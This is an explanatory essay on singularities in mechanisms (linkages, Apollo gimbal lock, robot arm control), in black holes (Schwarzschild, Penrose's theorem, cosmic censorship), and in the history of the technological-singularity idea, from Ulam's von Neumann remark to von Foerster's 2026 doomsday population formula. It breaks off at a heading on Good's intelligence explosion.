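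Let r be the length of the cranks, d the distance between the axles, and α and β the angles of the two cranks, measured from the line through the axles. The ends of the cranks stay a distance d apart only if

sin((β − α)/2) × [r sin((β − α)/2) − d sin((β + α)/2)] = 0.

A product is zero when either factor is zero, so the possible positions form two curves, one where β equals α and the linkage is a parallelogram, and one where the linkage is crossed. The curves meet where the linkage is flat, and each meeting point is a node, like the one on the curve y² = x³ + x² in the first section. If d is twice r and both cranks point from the first axle towards the second, the second crank can leave the flat position at the same speed and in the same direction as the first, or at three times that speed in the opposite direction. Locomotive builders dealt with this by fitting a second set of rods on the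 other side of the engine, a quarter turn out of step, so that the two sets were never flat together.

Zlatanov, Bonev and Gosselin, in *Constraint Singularities as Configuration Space Singularities*, describe the equivalent for other four-bar linkages. If a linkage with four unequal links can flatten, its possible positions form a figure eight, with the flat position at the crossing point. If all four links are equal, the positions form three closed curves with three crossing points. On one curve the coupling rod stays parallel to the base, and on the other two it rotates about a fixed point. K. H. Hunt, who wrote on the geometry of mechanisms, called such crossings "uncertainty configurations" in 1978.

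More complicated machines can also change function at such a point. Zlatanov and his co-authors made a plastic model of a three-legged robot whose platform moves without rotating in one mode and rotates about a fixed centre in another. When the platform is unrotated and directly above the centre of the base, it briefly has five independent motions instead of three. The model has essentially the same design as a positioning robot at Seoul National University that had malfunctioned.

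### Two Jacobians and three types

A mechanism's links impose equations on its input and output positions. Differentiating these equations with respect to time gives a relation between speeds,

A x′ + B q′ = 0,

where q′ is the list of input speeds, x′ the list of output speeds, and A and B are Jacobian matrices that depend on the position. In 1990 Clément Gosselin and Jorge Angeles classified singular configurations by which of the two matrices cannot be inverted. *Geometric Jacobians Derivation and Kinematic Singularity Analysis for Smokie Robot Manipulator* (2017) credits them with first recognising that different classes of mechanism have different kinds of singularity.

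The crank and piston can illustrate all three types. Let θ be the crank's angle from the piston's path and x the distance from the crank's axle to the piston. If the crank is the input, the relation is

(x − r cos θ) x′ + (x r sin θ) θ′ = 0,

so A and B are just the numbers in brackets.

- If only B is singular, the output loses a direction of motion. This happens at dead centre, where sin θ is zero. The piston's speed must then be zero at any crank speed.
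- If only A is singular, the output can move although the motors are locked. Here the connecting rod has to be at right angles to the piston's path, which is possible only if it is shorter than the crank. The equation then makes the crank's speed zero but puts no limit on the piston's.
- If both are singular, both problems occur. This requires a rod exactly as long as the crank, folded back along it so that the piston sits over the axle. The equation becomes 0 = 0. The crank can turn while the piston stays where it is, or the two can move together.

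The type depends on which part is treated as the input. If the piston drives the crank, dead centre belongs to the second type, because the crank can move slightly while the piston is locked. For the 10 cm crank and 30 cm rod, a hundredth of a millimetre of play at the piston lets the crank swing about 0.7 degrees either way.

In a serial robot arm, where each joint carries the next, A is always invertible, so only the first type occurs. The second type is a problem for parallel machines, in which several legs support one platform. In the Orthoglide, a machine tool with three legs, it occurs when the ends of the legs' bars all lie in one plane. The legs can then resist forces within that plane but not a push at right angles to it. *Kinematic Analysis of a New Parallel Machine Tool* (2007) calls such positions "particularly undesirable, because the structure cannot resist any force and control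 is lost", which is slightly too strong. The Orthoglide's designers can exclude singularities of the first type by limiting the motors' travel.

Hunt's uncertainty configurations are not the same as the third type, and Zlatanov and colleagues warn against confusing the two. With one input and one output, A and B can both be zero only where the constraint degenerates. With several inputs and outputs, both matrices can be singular while the constraints remain independent, so the mechanism as a whole gains no extra motion. In *Kinematic Singularities of Mechanisms Revisited* (2017), Müller and Zlatanov separate the cases by asking whether a different choice of input or output would help, as it does for an engine at dead centre but not for a flattened parallelogram.

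### A robot arm at full stretch

Consider an arm with two links, each 1 m long, whose hand moves straight outwards from the shoulder at 0.1 m/s. Let θ now be the angle by which the elbow is bent, with θ = 0 for a straight arm. The hand is 2 cos(θ/2) metres from the shoulder. Differentiating this shows that the elbow has to straighten at

0.1 / sin(θ/2) radians per second.

| Elbow angle | Distance short of full reach | Required elbow speed |
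|---|---|---|
| 90° | 586 mm | 0.14 rad/s |
| 10° | 7.6 mm | 1.15 rad/s |
| 1° | 0.08 mm | 11.5 rad/s |

The required elbow speed tends to infinity as the arm straightens, so no motor can follow this command to the end, even though the elbow has only a finite angle left to turn. At 0.1 m/s the hand covers the last 7.6 mm in 0.076 seconds, and the elbow must turn through its last 10 degrees in that time.

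At full stretch, both joints move the hand only sideways, so the Jacobian that relates joint speeds to hand speed has rank one instead of two. The infinite speed comes from requiring the hand to move inwards or outwards, the direction that has been lost. The shoulder alone can still move the hand sideways at an ordinary speed. The arm can also bring the hand back in with the elbow bent either to the left or to the right.

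### Gimbal lock on the Apollo spacecraft

Gyroscopes and motors kept a platform inside the Apollo spacecraft in a fixed orientation relative to the stars while the spacecraft turned around it. Three gimbals, which are pivoted frames nested inside one another, supported the platform, and the guidance computer determined the spacecraft's orientation from the angles between them.

When the middle angle reaches 90 degrees, the inner and outer axes are parallel and the gimbals can no longer accommodate rotation in every direction. O'Reilly's *A Geometric Perspective on Gimbal Lock in the Apollo program* explains that if the spacecraft then rotates about a line perpendicular to the plane of the gimbals, the platform has to turn with it and stops being a reference. As the middle angle approaches 90 degrees, the outer gimbal may have to turn much faster than the spacecraft, 5.8 times as fast at 80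 degrees and 57 times as fast at 89 degrees.

A fourth gimbal would have prevented gimbal lock. NASA's engineers chose three because the simpler unit was lighter, cheaper and more reliable, and used less power, according to *Apollo Experience Report* (Holley, Swingle and colleagues, 1976). They expected that crews could avoid gimbal lock in all normal manoeuvres, would be warned if they came close, and could recover if it happened. *Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control Systems* (Hoag, 1969) gives the resulting rule that the spacecraft's thrust axis had to stay at least about 10 degrees from the platform's inner axis.

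The rule did not always work. On Apollo 7 and Apollo 9, air drag and small differences in gravity tended to turn the spacecraft towards the forbidden directions, and each drifted into gimbal lock once when nobody was watching. Neither crew was alarmed, though both complained about the constraint. During Apollo 11, gimbal lock made the lunar module lose its attitude reference while returning to the command module, and the crew used the backup guidance system to control its attitude (Ragsdale, *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*). Gimbal lock does not damage the platform, and a crew could realign it by sighting on stars. Hoag, who had helped choose the three-gimbal design, admitted that he was not a disinterested observer, but by April 1969 he thought engineers starting again would "without a doubt" choose a unit that worked in every attitude.

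People also use "gimbal lock" for a problem with coordinates that can occur without gimbals. In Ragsdale's example, an aircraft heading east flies a perfect loop. As its nose passes the vertical, its heading jumps from east to west and its roll angle from 0 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft turns smoothly. Programmers can remove this singularity by describing the orientation with different numbers. Changing the numbers would not have freed the platform on Apollo, which is why O'Reilly distinguishes the physical phenomenon from the coordinate singularity.

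### How robot controllers cope

A controller can keep an arm away from singular configurations if it has a measure of how close they are. One common measure is manipulability, the square root of the determinant of JJᵀ, where J is the arm's Jacobian and Jᵀ is its transpose. For the two-link arm it equals the sine of the elbow angle, which is 1 at 90 degrees, 0.17 at 10 degrees and 0 at full stretch. *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions* (2025) describes a controller for a robot arm in space that opposes further motion towards a singularity once such a measure falls below a threshold. *Task-Space Singularity Avoidance for Control Affine Systems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats distance from singularity as a safety constraint, which the controller enforces by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

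Avoidance is not always practical, because many tasks need positions near the edge of an arm's reach. The standard alternative is damped least squares. Instead of inverting the Jacobian exactly, the controller sets the joint speeds to

q′ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹ x′,

where x′ is now the commanded hand velocity, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small damping constant. This minimises the squared error in the hand's velocity plus λ² times the squared joint speeds. A larger λ means slower joints and a larger error.

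With λ = 0.05, damping hardly affects the two-link arm at 90 degrees. At 10 degrees the elbow turns at 0.81 rad/s and the hand moves outwards at 71 mm/s instead of the commanded 100. At 1 degree the elbow turns at only 0.27 rad/s, compared with 11.5 without damping, and the hand moves at 2.4 mm/s. At exactly full stretch, the formula gives zero for both joint speeds in response to a command to pull the hand straight in, so the arm does not move. A programmer has to add something that bends the elbow first.

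Since about 2020, many researchers have trained neural networks to calculate joint angles from a desired hand position, a problem called inverse kinematics. A simple network trained to minimise its average squared error has trouble when there is more than one right answer, because it tends to output their average. If the hand of our arm should be 1.41 m from the shoulder, the elbow can be bent 90 degrees to the left or to the right. The average of these two solutions is a straight arm, which is singular and overshoots the target by 59 cm.

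Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee (2026), in *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics*, compared 12 methods on a model of the Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints. They generated 500 target positions, some from joint angles near a wrist singularity, and counted a solution as successful if the hand came within 1 mm of the target. All five conventional iterative methods succeeded every time. The table gives the results for four learned methods, alone and with damped least squares refining the network's answer.

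| Learned method | Success alone | Success after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0% | 100% |
| CycleIK | 0% | 98.6% |
| GGIK | 0% | 100% |
| IKFlow | 58.6% | 100% |

IKFlow and GGIK generate many candidate solutions (100 and 50 in this test) instead of one. Refining the plain network's answers took 3.4 steps on average, compared with 11.1 when damped least squares started from scratch. However, damped least squares also succeeded without the network.

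The experiment is a much weaker test of behaviour near singularities. It measured only the hand's position, but a wrist singularity affects the hand's orientation. The Jacobian's condition number, the ratio of its strongest response to its weakest, becomes infinite at a singularity, but in this experiment it never rose above about 58. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee also report that IKFlow's solutions became less varied at condition numbers above 100, which is hard to reconcile with that maximum. The plain network missed by 7 mm on average even for the best-conditioned targets, so its failure is mostly ordinary inaccuracy. IKFlow's success rate did fall from 63% on familiar targets to 33% on those near the wrist singularity, but the position Jacobian was not close to singular there, so unfamiliar joint angles seem a more likely cause than the singularity.

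Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, has been tested even less in this way. *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics* found no reinforcement learning study that reported performance by closeness to a singularity, and *Intelligent Singularity Avoidance in UR10 Robotic Arm Path Planning* (2026) notes that most such studies focus on collisions and trajectories.

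### Which singular positions are unpredictable

At a mechanical singularity, a machine's behaviour may become unpredictable or its forces may become infinite. Most machines show only one of these effects, and some show neither, although popular definitions often describe a singularity in terms of them. *More about Singularities*, a help page for the computer-aided design program CATIA, is more precise. It distinguishes bifurcation singularities from lock-up singularities, in which the mechanism cannot reach some positions.

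An arm at full stretch and a crank-driven press at dead centre both behave predictably. The arm cannot move its hand outwards, and the press exerts a very large force. If a controller tries to pull the hand in, the software determines whether the elbow bends left or right. A platform in gimbal lock is also predictable, since it turns with the spacecraft. The crew lose their record of which way the spacecraft is pointing, but the laws of motion still determine its orientation.

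When the output can move while the motors are locked, the motors no longer determine its motion. An example is a steam engine at rest at dead centre. If steam pushes the piston inwards from its outermost position, the crank can turn either way. For small angles, the torque is proportional to the crank's angle from dead centre and pushes it further away, as gravity does with Maxwell's balanced rock. The direction of turning is therefore sensitive to the starting angle, but each starting angle still leads to only one motion. In a real engine, friction may hold the crank still.

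The flattened parallelogram comes closest to non-uniqueness, because its geometry allows two different motions from the same position. However, if both cranks are already turning the same way at the same speed, their momentum normally carries them through the flat position as a parallelogram. If the linkage starts from rest, or a load holds back the second crank, the outcome may depend on friction and a fraction of a millimetre of play in the bearings.

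## Singularities and horizons in black holes

A black hole is a region of spacetime from which nothing, including light, can escape. Its boundary is the event horizon. General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts a singularity inside. The theory breaks down at the singularity but not at the horizon, though popular writers often treat the two as one. Physicists also mistook the horizon for a singularity for about forty years because of a fault in their coordinates, like the one that makes an aircraft's heading jump as it flies a loop.

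### Schwarzschild's two bad radii

The astronomer Karl Schwarzschild found the first exact solution of Einstein's equations while he was ill during the First World War. Schwarzschild (1916), in *On the Gravitational Field of a Mass Point according to Einstein's Theory*, worked out the gravitational field around a single point mass. In units where the gravitational constant G and the speed of light c both equal 1, textbooks write his solution as

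ds² = −(1 − 2M/r) dt² + dr²/(1 − 2M/r) + r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²).

Here M is the mass, t is the time on clocks far away, and θ and φ are angles. A circle around the mass at radius r has circumference 2πr. The formula, called a metric, gives the separation ds between neighbouring events. In these units mass, distance and time can be converted into one another, and the Sun's mass is about 1.5 km, or 4.9 microseconds.

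The formula is undefined at two radii. At r = 2M, the coefficient of dt² is zero and the coefficient of dr² requires division by zero. At r = 0, the term 2M/r is infinite.

To find out whether a singularity belongs to spacetime or only to the coordinates, physicists calculate a quantity that has the same value in all coordinates. One such quantity is the Kretschmann scalar, a measure of curvature, which equals 48M²/r⁶ for this solution. At r = 2M it is 3/(4M⁴), which is finite and decreases as the mass increases. It grows without limit as r approaches 0, so the singularity there belongs to spacetime itself.

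The fault at r = 2M disappears if we replace t by v = t + r + 2M ln|r/2M − 1|, which is constant along a light ray travelling inwards. The metric becomes

ds² = −(1 − 2M/r) dv² + 2 dv dr + r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²),

and every coefficient is finite at r = 2M. There is no degeneracy either. The coefficients for v and r form a matrix with rows (−(1 − 2M/r), 1) and (1, 0), and its determinant is −1 at every radius.

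### How long it took to see this

Schwarzschild's own coordinates hid the problem. Einstein's papers of November 1915 allowed only coordinates that met a certain condition on the metric's determinant, and the solution in those coordinates contained a constant that Schwarzschild had to fix. He chose it so that the discontinuity fell at the origin, where he supposed the mass to be. *The Schwarzschild metric* (Fromholz, Poisson and Will, 2013) explains that his "origin" is really the event horizon, a sphere of circumference 4πM.

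In 1917, the mathematician David Hilbert thought that the singularity at r = 2M was real. He would accept that a change of coordinates removed a singularity only if the change was itself smooth and reversible at the singular point. Landsman (2022), in *Penrose's 1965 singularity theorem*, points out that this requirement defeats the purpose of changing coordinates. The logarithm in the formula for v above must be infinite at r = 2M to cancel an infinity in t.

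Georges Lemaître, a Belgian cosmologist, correctly called the singularity at r = 2M "fictitious" in 1933, but few people knew his work. Senovilla and Garfinkle (2014), in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem*, call the decades of confusion that followed his paper "a mysterious story". In 1939 Einstein argued that matter could never be squeezed within that radius, because particles orbiting there would have to reach the speed of light. A month before Einstein's paper, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder published a model of a collapsing star. In their model the matter falls instead of orbiting, and it passes r = 2M in a finite time, as measured by a clock falling with it. Distant observers see it approach that radius but never reach it.

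According to Landsman, Wolfgang Rindler introduced the term "event horizon" in 1956 without mentioning Schwarzschild's solution, and David Finkelstein described r = 2M as a one-way membrane in 1958 without using Rindler's term. Roger Penrose combined the term with the description in 1968. Until the 1930s, almost nobody worried about r = 0, the real singularity. Newton's theory has a similar infinity at a point mass, and no known star was nearly small enough for the singularity to matter.

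### What Penrose proved

In the Oppenheimer–Snyder model the star is a perfect sphere, so all its matter falls towards one point. Many physicists suspected that small irregularities would make the matter miss, and that real stars would form no singularity. Penrose (1965), in *Gravitational Collapse and Space-Time Singularities*, showed that irregularities do not help once the collapse has gone far enough. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, a paper of 2026, puts the theorem's assumptions in three parts, which in words are roughly these:

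- Energy is never negative in a way that would let gravity spread light rays apart instead of focusing them.
- There is a Cauchy surface, an "instant" of the whole universe that determines everything before and after it, and this surface is infinite in extent.
- There is a trapped surface. If a closed surface such as a sphere emits a flash of light, one front normally moves outwards and grows while the other moves inwards and shrinks. At a trapped surface both fronts shrink.

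The conclusion is that the path of at least one light ray comes to an end after a finite length and cannot continue. (No clock can travel with a light ray, so physicists measure the length with a substitute for time called an affine parameter.)

The proof uses the hyperbolic growth described in the first section. If x is the fractional rate at which the area of one of the shrinking fronts decreases, the first assumption implies that x′ is at least x²/2. Starting from x₀, x must therefore become infinite by the time the parameter reaches 2/x₀, where neighbouring rays have come to a focus. This can happen without a singularity in spacetime. In flat space, for example, a spherical flash of light directed inwards shrinks to a point, passes through it and spreads out again.

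Penrose then supposed that every ray lasts long enough to reach its focus. The boundary of the region that the trapped surface can influence would then be finite and closed. But the second assumption implies that this boundary would have to cover all of an infinite Cauchy surface, which a finite, closed boundary cannot do. At least one ray must therefore end before reaching its focus.

Influenced by this theorem, physicists came to define a singularity as a path that ends, not as a place where density or curvature is infinite. This definition is more practical because spacetime by definition contains only points where the geometry is well-behaved, so no point in it can be a singularity, but one can follow a path and find that it stops. The definition must also require the spacetime to be as large as possible. Otherwise, cutting a hole in a flat sheet would make it singular, as the Stanford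 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) illustrates.

In Schwarzschild's solution the two definitions agree, because every path that enters the horizon ends at r = 0, where the curvature is infinite. In general, neither implies the other. Senovilla and Garfinkle note the odd result that the curvature along an ending path can grow no faster than the inverse square of the remaining time, although Penrose's theorem does not establish that it grows at all. In 1955 Amal Kumar Raychaudhuri derived an infinite density, but only for dust that does not rotate. Penrose's theorem applies to far more cases, though it gives much less detail about each one.

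Penrose's theorem also proves less than its reputation suggests. Penrose shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that general relativity robustly predicts black holes, but Landsman objects that the theorem does not establish that an event horizon forms, which would make the object black, or that a physical singularity ends the path, which would make it a hole.

Penrose listed four ways to avoid real singularities. Energy might be negative somewhere, Einstein's equations might be wrong, spacetime might continue beyond the region in the model, or the concept of spacetime might lose its meaning at very high curvature, perhaps for quantum reasons. Many physicists favour the fourth.

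### In what sense prediction fails

Penrose's second assumption means that the state of the spacetime at one instant determines everything else in it. The theory therefore predicts every event that someone falling into the singularity meets, and it contains no events after her path ends. This resembles the growth equation at year 10, except that physicists can estimate where general relativity stops being reliable. In a black hole of the Sun's mass, they expect the curvature to become strong enough for quantum effects to dominate about 10⁻²² metres from the centre.

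General relativity puts no limits on what might come out of a visible, or "naked", singularity, so even complete knowledge of the past would not determine what happens outside it. Roy Kerr's 1963 solution for a rotating mass has a naked singularity if the spin is large enough relative to the mass. In a footnote to the 1965 paper, Penrose left open whether naked singularities ever have to form. In 1969 he proposed what physicists now call weak cosmic censorship, the conjecture that when matter collapses, an event horizon hides any singularity that results.

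Strong cosmic censorship concerns observers who have fallen into a black hole. A Kerr black hole spinning below its maximum rate has an inner surface, the Cauchy horizon, beyond which the initial state no longer determines what happens. The curvature there is finite, but the equations allow more than one continuation, so the solution loses uniqueness without blowing up. According to the strong conjecture, small disturbances destroy such surfaces in realistic black holes. Neither the weak nor the strong conjecture has a general proof.

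Stephen Hawking argued that prediction fails even when a horizon hides the singularity. He had found that quantum effects make a black hole radiate, lose mass and eventually disappear. In quantum theory, the fullest description of a system is a pure state. Pure states normally develop reversibly into other pure states, so the final state determines the initial one. Hawking (1976) claimed that black holes break this rule. The radiation comes from pairs of particles. One of each pair always falls in, and the other may escape. Observers outside know only the hole's mass, charge and angular momentum. Once the hole has gone, they are left with a mixed state, which is a list of possible states with their probabilities.

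This limit on prediction would add to the one set by the uncertainty principle, since even someone who knew the initial state completely could not predict a definite final state. The horizon keeps information from coming out, the singularity ends the paths of whatever carried it, and evaporation then removes the interior where it might still have been. Hawking's preprint of August 1975 was titled *Fundamental Breakdown of Physics in Gravitational Collapse*, according to MoPOP's museum record, but he replaced "physics" with "predictability" in the published title.

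Whether black holes destroy information is still an open question. Unruh and Wald (2017), in *Information Loss*, describe more than forty years of controversy and consider the arguments for loss strong, at least if spacetime is treated classically. Hawking first argued that information is lost, but changed his mind in 2004. Since 2019, calculations of the entropy of Hawking radiation have persuaded many physicists that the information comes out, although it remains unclear how.

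### Falling through a horizon

The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has a mass of about four million Suns, and its horizon has a radius of about 12 million km. If a person two metres tall falls in feet first, gravity pulls harder on her feet than on her head, but at the horizon the difference is only about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's surface gravity, too small for her to notice. At the horizon of a black hole of ten solar masses, the difference is about 20 million times the Earth's surface gravity, and the stretching would kill her long before she got there. General relativity therefore predicts that she would notice nothing special at the horizon only if the black hole is large. Some physicists have argued since 2012 that quantum effects might make the crossing violent.

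After crossing the horizon, she can still see the outside, because light continues to fall in behind her. But the singularity lies in her future, and whatever she does, she reaches it within about 62 seconds.

Her friends at a safe distance never see her cross the horizon. Her signals arrive further and further apart, and the light from her last moments outside reddens, its frequency falling by a factor of about 2.7 every 80 seconds. In practice she soon fades from view, and no later observation from outside can show them what happened to her.

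No local measurement can detect an event horizon, because its position depends on the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that where it is today depends on what someone throws in tomorrow. Suppose a hollow shell with the mass of four million Suns collapses at the speed of light around a person at its centre. The space around her is flat until the shell arrives, and no warning can reach her before it does. The horizon forms at the centre about 40 seconds before the shell shrinks to r = 2M, then spreads outwards. If she is still at the centre when it forms, she can no longer escape, and she cannot detect this by any measurement.

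### Two analogies for human history

Writers on AI have drawn two analogies from black holes. Vernor Vinge compared the technological singularity to the centre of a black hole, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the phrase "event horizon".

If a future event is like a black hole's singularity, present theories fail there, both for the people who live through it and for those who try to forecast it, though a better theory might succeed.

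If the event is like the horizon, it hides what lies beyond from anyone who has not crossed. The people who cross may notice nothing, and the same laws still apply to them. But people outside can still calculate what happens beyond a horizon, even though they can't observe it. Her friends outside can work out that she has at most 62 seconds left. A date beyond which nobody can forecast anything is therefore not much like an event horizon, unless the theory needed for the forecast also fails there.

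## Von Neumann's remark, the doomsday equation and Good's intelligence explosion, 1958 to 1965

The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers, died on 8 February 1957. In a 1958 obituary, his friend Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" for a turning point in human history. Over the next few years, three engineers published a population formula that becomes infinite in 2026, and a statistician argued that machines able to design better machines would far surpass human intelligence. These ideas began separately, though later writers often conflate them.

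### One sentence in an obituary

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them" would have to end. He did not explain what he meant by "essential singularity".

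Ulam's sentence about the singularity is a paraphrase without quotation marks. Just before it, he quoted von Neumann directly on the possibility that people might lose their curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. Ulam did not say when the conversation took place, which of them had used the word "singularity" or what would cause the change. He did not mention computers or machine intelligence in the sentence, although he described von Neumann's work on computing and automata three pages later.

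In his work on automata, von Neumann suggested that machines above a critical size could build others more complex than themselves, and that this process could become explosive. He may have had this idea in mind during the conversation, but Ulam did not connect it to the remark. Vernor Vinge linked the remark to superhuman intelligence decades later.

Ulam's first draft survives in the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). On 30 December 1957, Ulam sent it to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the institute in Princeton where von Neumann had been a professor, and explained that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. Oppenheimer replied ten days later that he would not change a word. The sentence about the singularity is the same in the draft and the published version.

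### Analytic continuation and history

On the next page of the obituary, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his views of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". The draft has "analytic prolongation", which is close to the French name for analytic continuation. Ulam replaced it with the standard English term, so he presumably meant the mathematical procedure rather than extrapolation in general.

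This suggests a reading of the singularity that Ulam did not state. Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, and a function does not approach any single value near an essential singularity. If von Neumann forecast events by continuing the past, a singularity would be a point in time beyond which his method could not forecast. On this interpretation, no one could work out what came afterwards, even with perfect knowledge of history.

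The mathematics does not fit this reading very well, because analytic continuation can usually go around an isolated singularity. A natural boundary, which blocks every path, would have been a better comparison for human affairs that "could not continue". A pole would also have described accelerating progress at least as well as an essential singularity. "Essential" may therefore simply mean "fundamental" here.

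The remark may also have been partly a joke. In the paragraph after it, Ulam described von Neumann's habit of making ironic comments on history in mathematical language, which often only mathematicians could appreciate.

Ulam thought von Neumann's forecasts could also fail where there was no singularity. He remembered most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, as "amazingly correct". But after 1945 von Neumann wrongly thought that another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. Ulam suggested that he had perhaps treated historical events as too rational, possibly because he relied too much on game theory.

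Von Neumann's own 1955 Fortune magazine essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, is better evidence of what he thought about accelerating technology. He argued that the Earth had become too small for it. Earlier industrial growth could spread into new territory, but new weapons and future attempts to control the climate would affect the whole world, which was still politically divided. He expected the crisis to deepen in the decades up to 1980 and thought nobody could say how it would end.

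He did not think governments could solve the problem by banning dangerous technologies, because the useful and harmful applications are too closely connected. He recommended patience, flexibility and day-to-day judgement. In the essay he discussed automation alongside nuclear energy and weather control, and he did not predict machines more intelligent than people. If the conversation with Ulam followed similar lines, it was probably about the strain that technology puts on human institutions. But the essay is about a crisis that people might manage, whereas Ulam's sentence sounds more final.

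### A formula for world population

Two years after the obituary, the word appeared with a date in a paper on population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to about two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

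They started from the equation

N′ = aN,

where N is the number of people and a, which they called productivity, is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as the population rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. The population then levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle.

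Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that humans might be different because they can communicate. In the language of game theory, animals that cannot communicate well have to play against each other. People can form coalitions, and if these become strong enough, humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better, so the three authors assumed that productivity is proportional to some power of N:

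a = a₀N^(1/k).

The constants a₀ and k have to come from the data. With this assumption, the solution of the equation is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t is the date, t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, and K depends on a₀ and k. This is hyperbolic growth, and if k is exactly 1 it is the same as in the first section.

A search of the literature produced 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

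N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

and the data typically deviated from it by about 7%. The authors called t₀ "doomsday" and also referred to it as an "interesting singularity". This is a correct use of the mathematical term. Since 0.99 is not a whole number, t₀ is a branch point at which the function is infinite, and if we round the power to 1 it becomes a pole. In neither case is it an essential singularity.

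The margin of error on t₀ was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was for show. Life.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему «конец света» 13 ноября 2026 года не наступил* (2026) points out that it was also von Foerster's birthday.

Under the formula, the population always doubles in about half the time left until doomsday, so most of the crowding comes extremely late. With one day to go, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, each with about two square metres of land. With one hour to go, each person has about a tenth of a square metre.

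### What the three authors wanted

The paper was partly a satire of a debate about population growth, in which optimists believed that technology would always produce enough food and pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists about food, because population had followed the curve through several technological revolutions. They concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

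They did not present this as inevitable, and wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to keep the population constant. They cared less about the level than about finding a way to hold it. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the mechanism had to act on births, and in 1960 it would have had to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The existing proposals they listed included heavy taxes on larger families and emigration into space. The only drawback they mentioned for emigration was that the travellers could not have a permit to return.

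Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* said that von Foerster, a father of three, did not really believe the prediction and was using the equation to draw attention to the problem.

Other readers took the date more literally, or at least reported it that way. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) appeared two weeks after the paper. In March 1961, Science printed a discussion under the paper's title, *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), which included a contribution from the paper's three authors. According to HeadTopics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026), a chemical industry witness used the forecast to defend pesticides before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963, and it also came up in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court in 1971.

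### Why the curve stopped fitting

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates. The last column gives the formula's annual growth rate, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
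| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% |

The formula predicted world population well for more than thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), notes that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was slightly ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, about halfway to doomsday.

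By then, however, the trend behind the formula had long since ended. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, according to UA.News. The population was then growing by about 2% a year, faster than the formula required, so it stayed above the predicted total until the 1990s, and anyone comparing only the totals would have noticed the change about three decades late.

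The prediction failed mainly because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for roughly this cut, although no worldwide peoplo-stat produced it. The population is still growing because people live longer and many are of an age to have children.

UA.News also suggests that von Foerster failed to foresee longer lives and lower child mortality. Both tend to increase population, so they cannot explain why it fell short of his forecast. In the paper, von Foerster did expect life spans to keep rising.

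More fundamentally, the good fit never established that larger populations cause faster growth. Twenty-four estimates of a smoothly rising total are not enough to separate the effect of population size from that of medicine, farming or anything else that improved over the same period. The link between size and growth later broke down, which the formula could not represent.

The formula would have failed before 2026 even if birth rates had not fallen. If a quarter of the population gave birth every year and nobody died, the growth rate would be 25%. The formula exceeds this rate about four years before doomsday. It also fails in the distant past, as the authors admitted, because it puts a single human being, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of the beginning of the universe.

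They had also argued that their forecast was becoming more reliable, because Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these margins assume that the same law continues to hold, and they don't account for the possibility that it changes.

### When the date came

Reports in November 2026 mostly treated the forecast as a curiosity that had been right for a surprisingly long time. Several got the mathematics wrong. UA.News, for example, wrote that von Foerster had assumed exponential growth, but a population growing exponentially doesn't become infinite at any finite date, so that assumption would not have produced a doomsday.

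The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, organised a meeting for 12 and 13 November 2026. Its announcement, *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, placed the meeting "just before" the end of the world. The programme included the mathematics of singularities and "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". The more serious subject was the approaching peak in world population and how societies might adapt to it. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

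### Good's intelligence explosion

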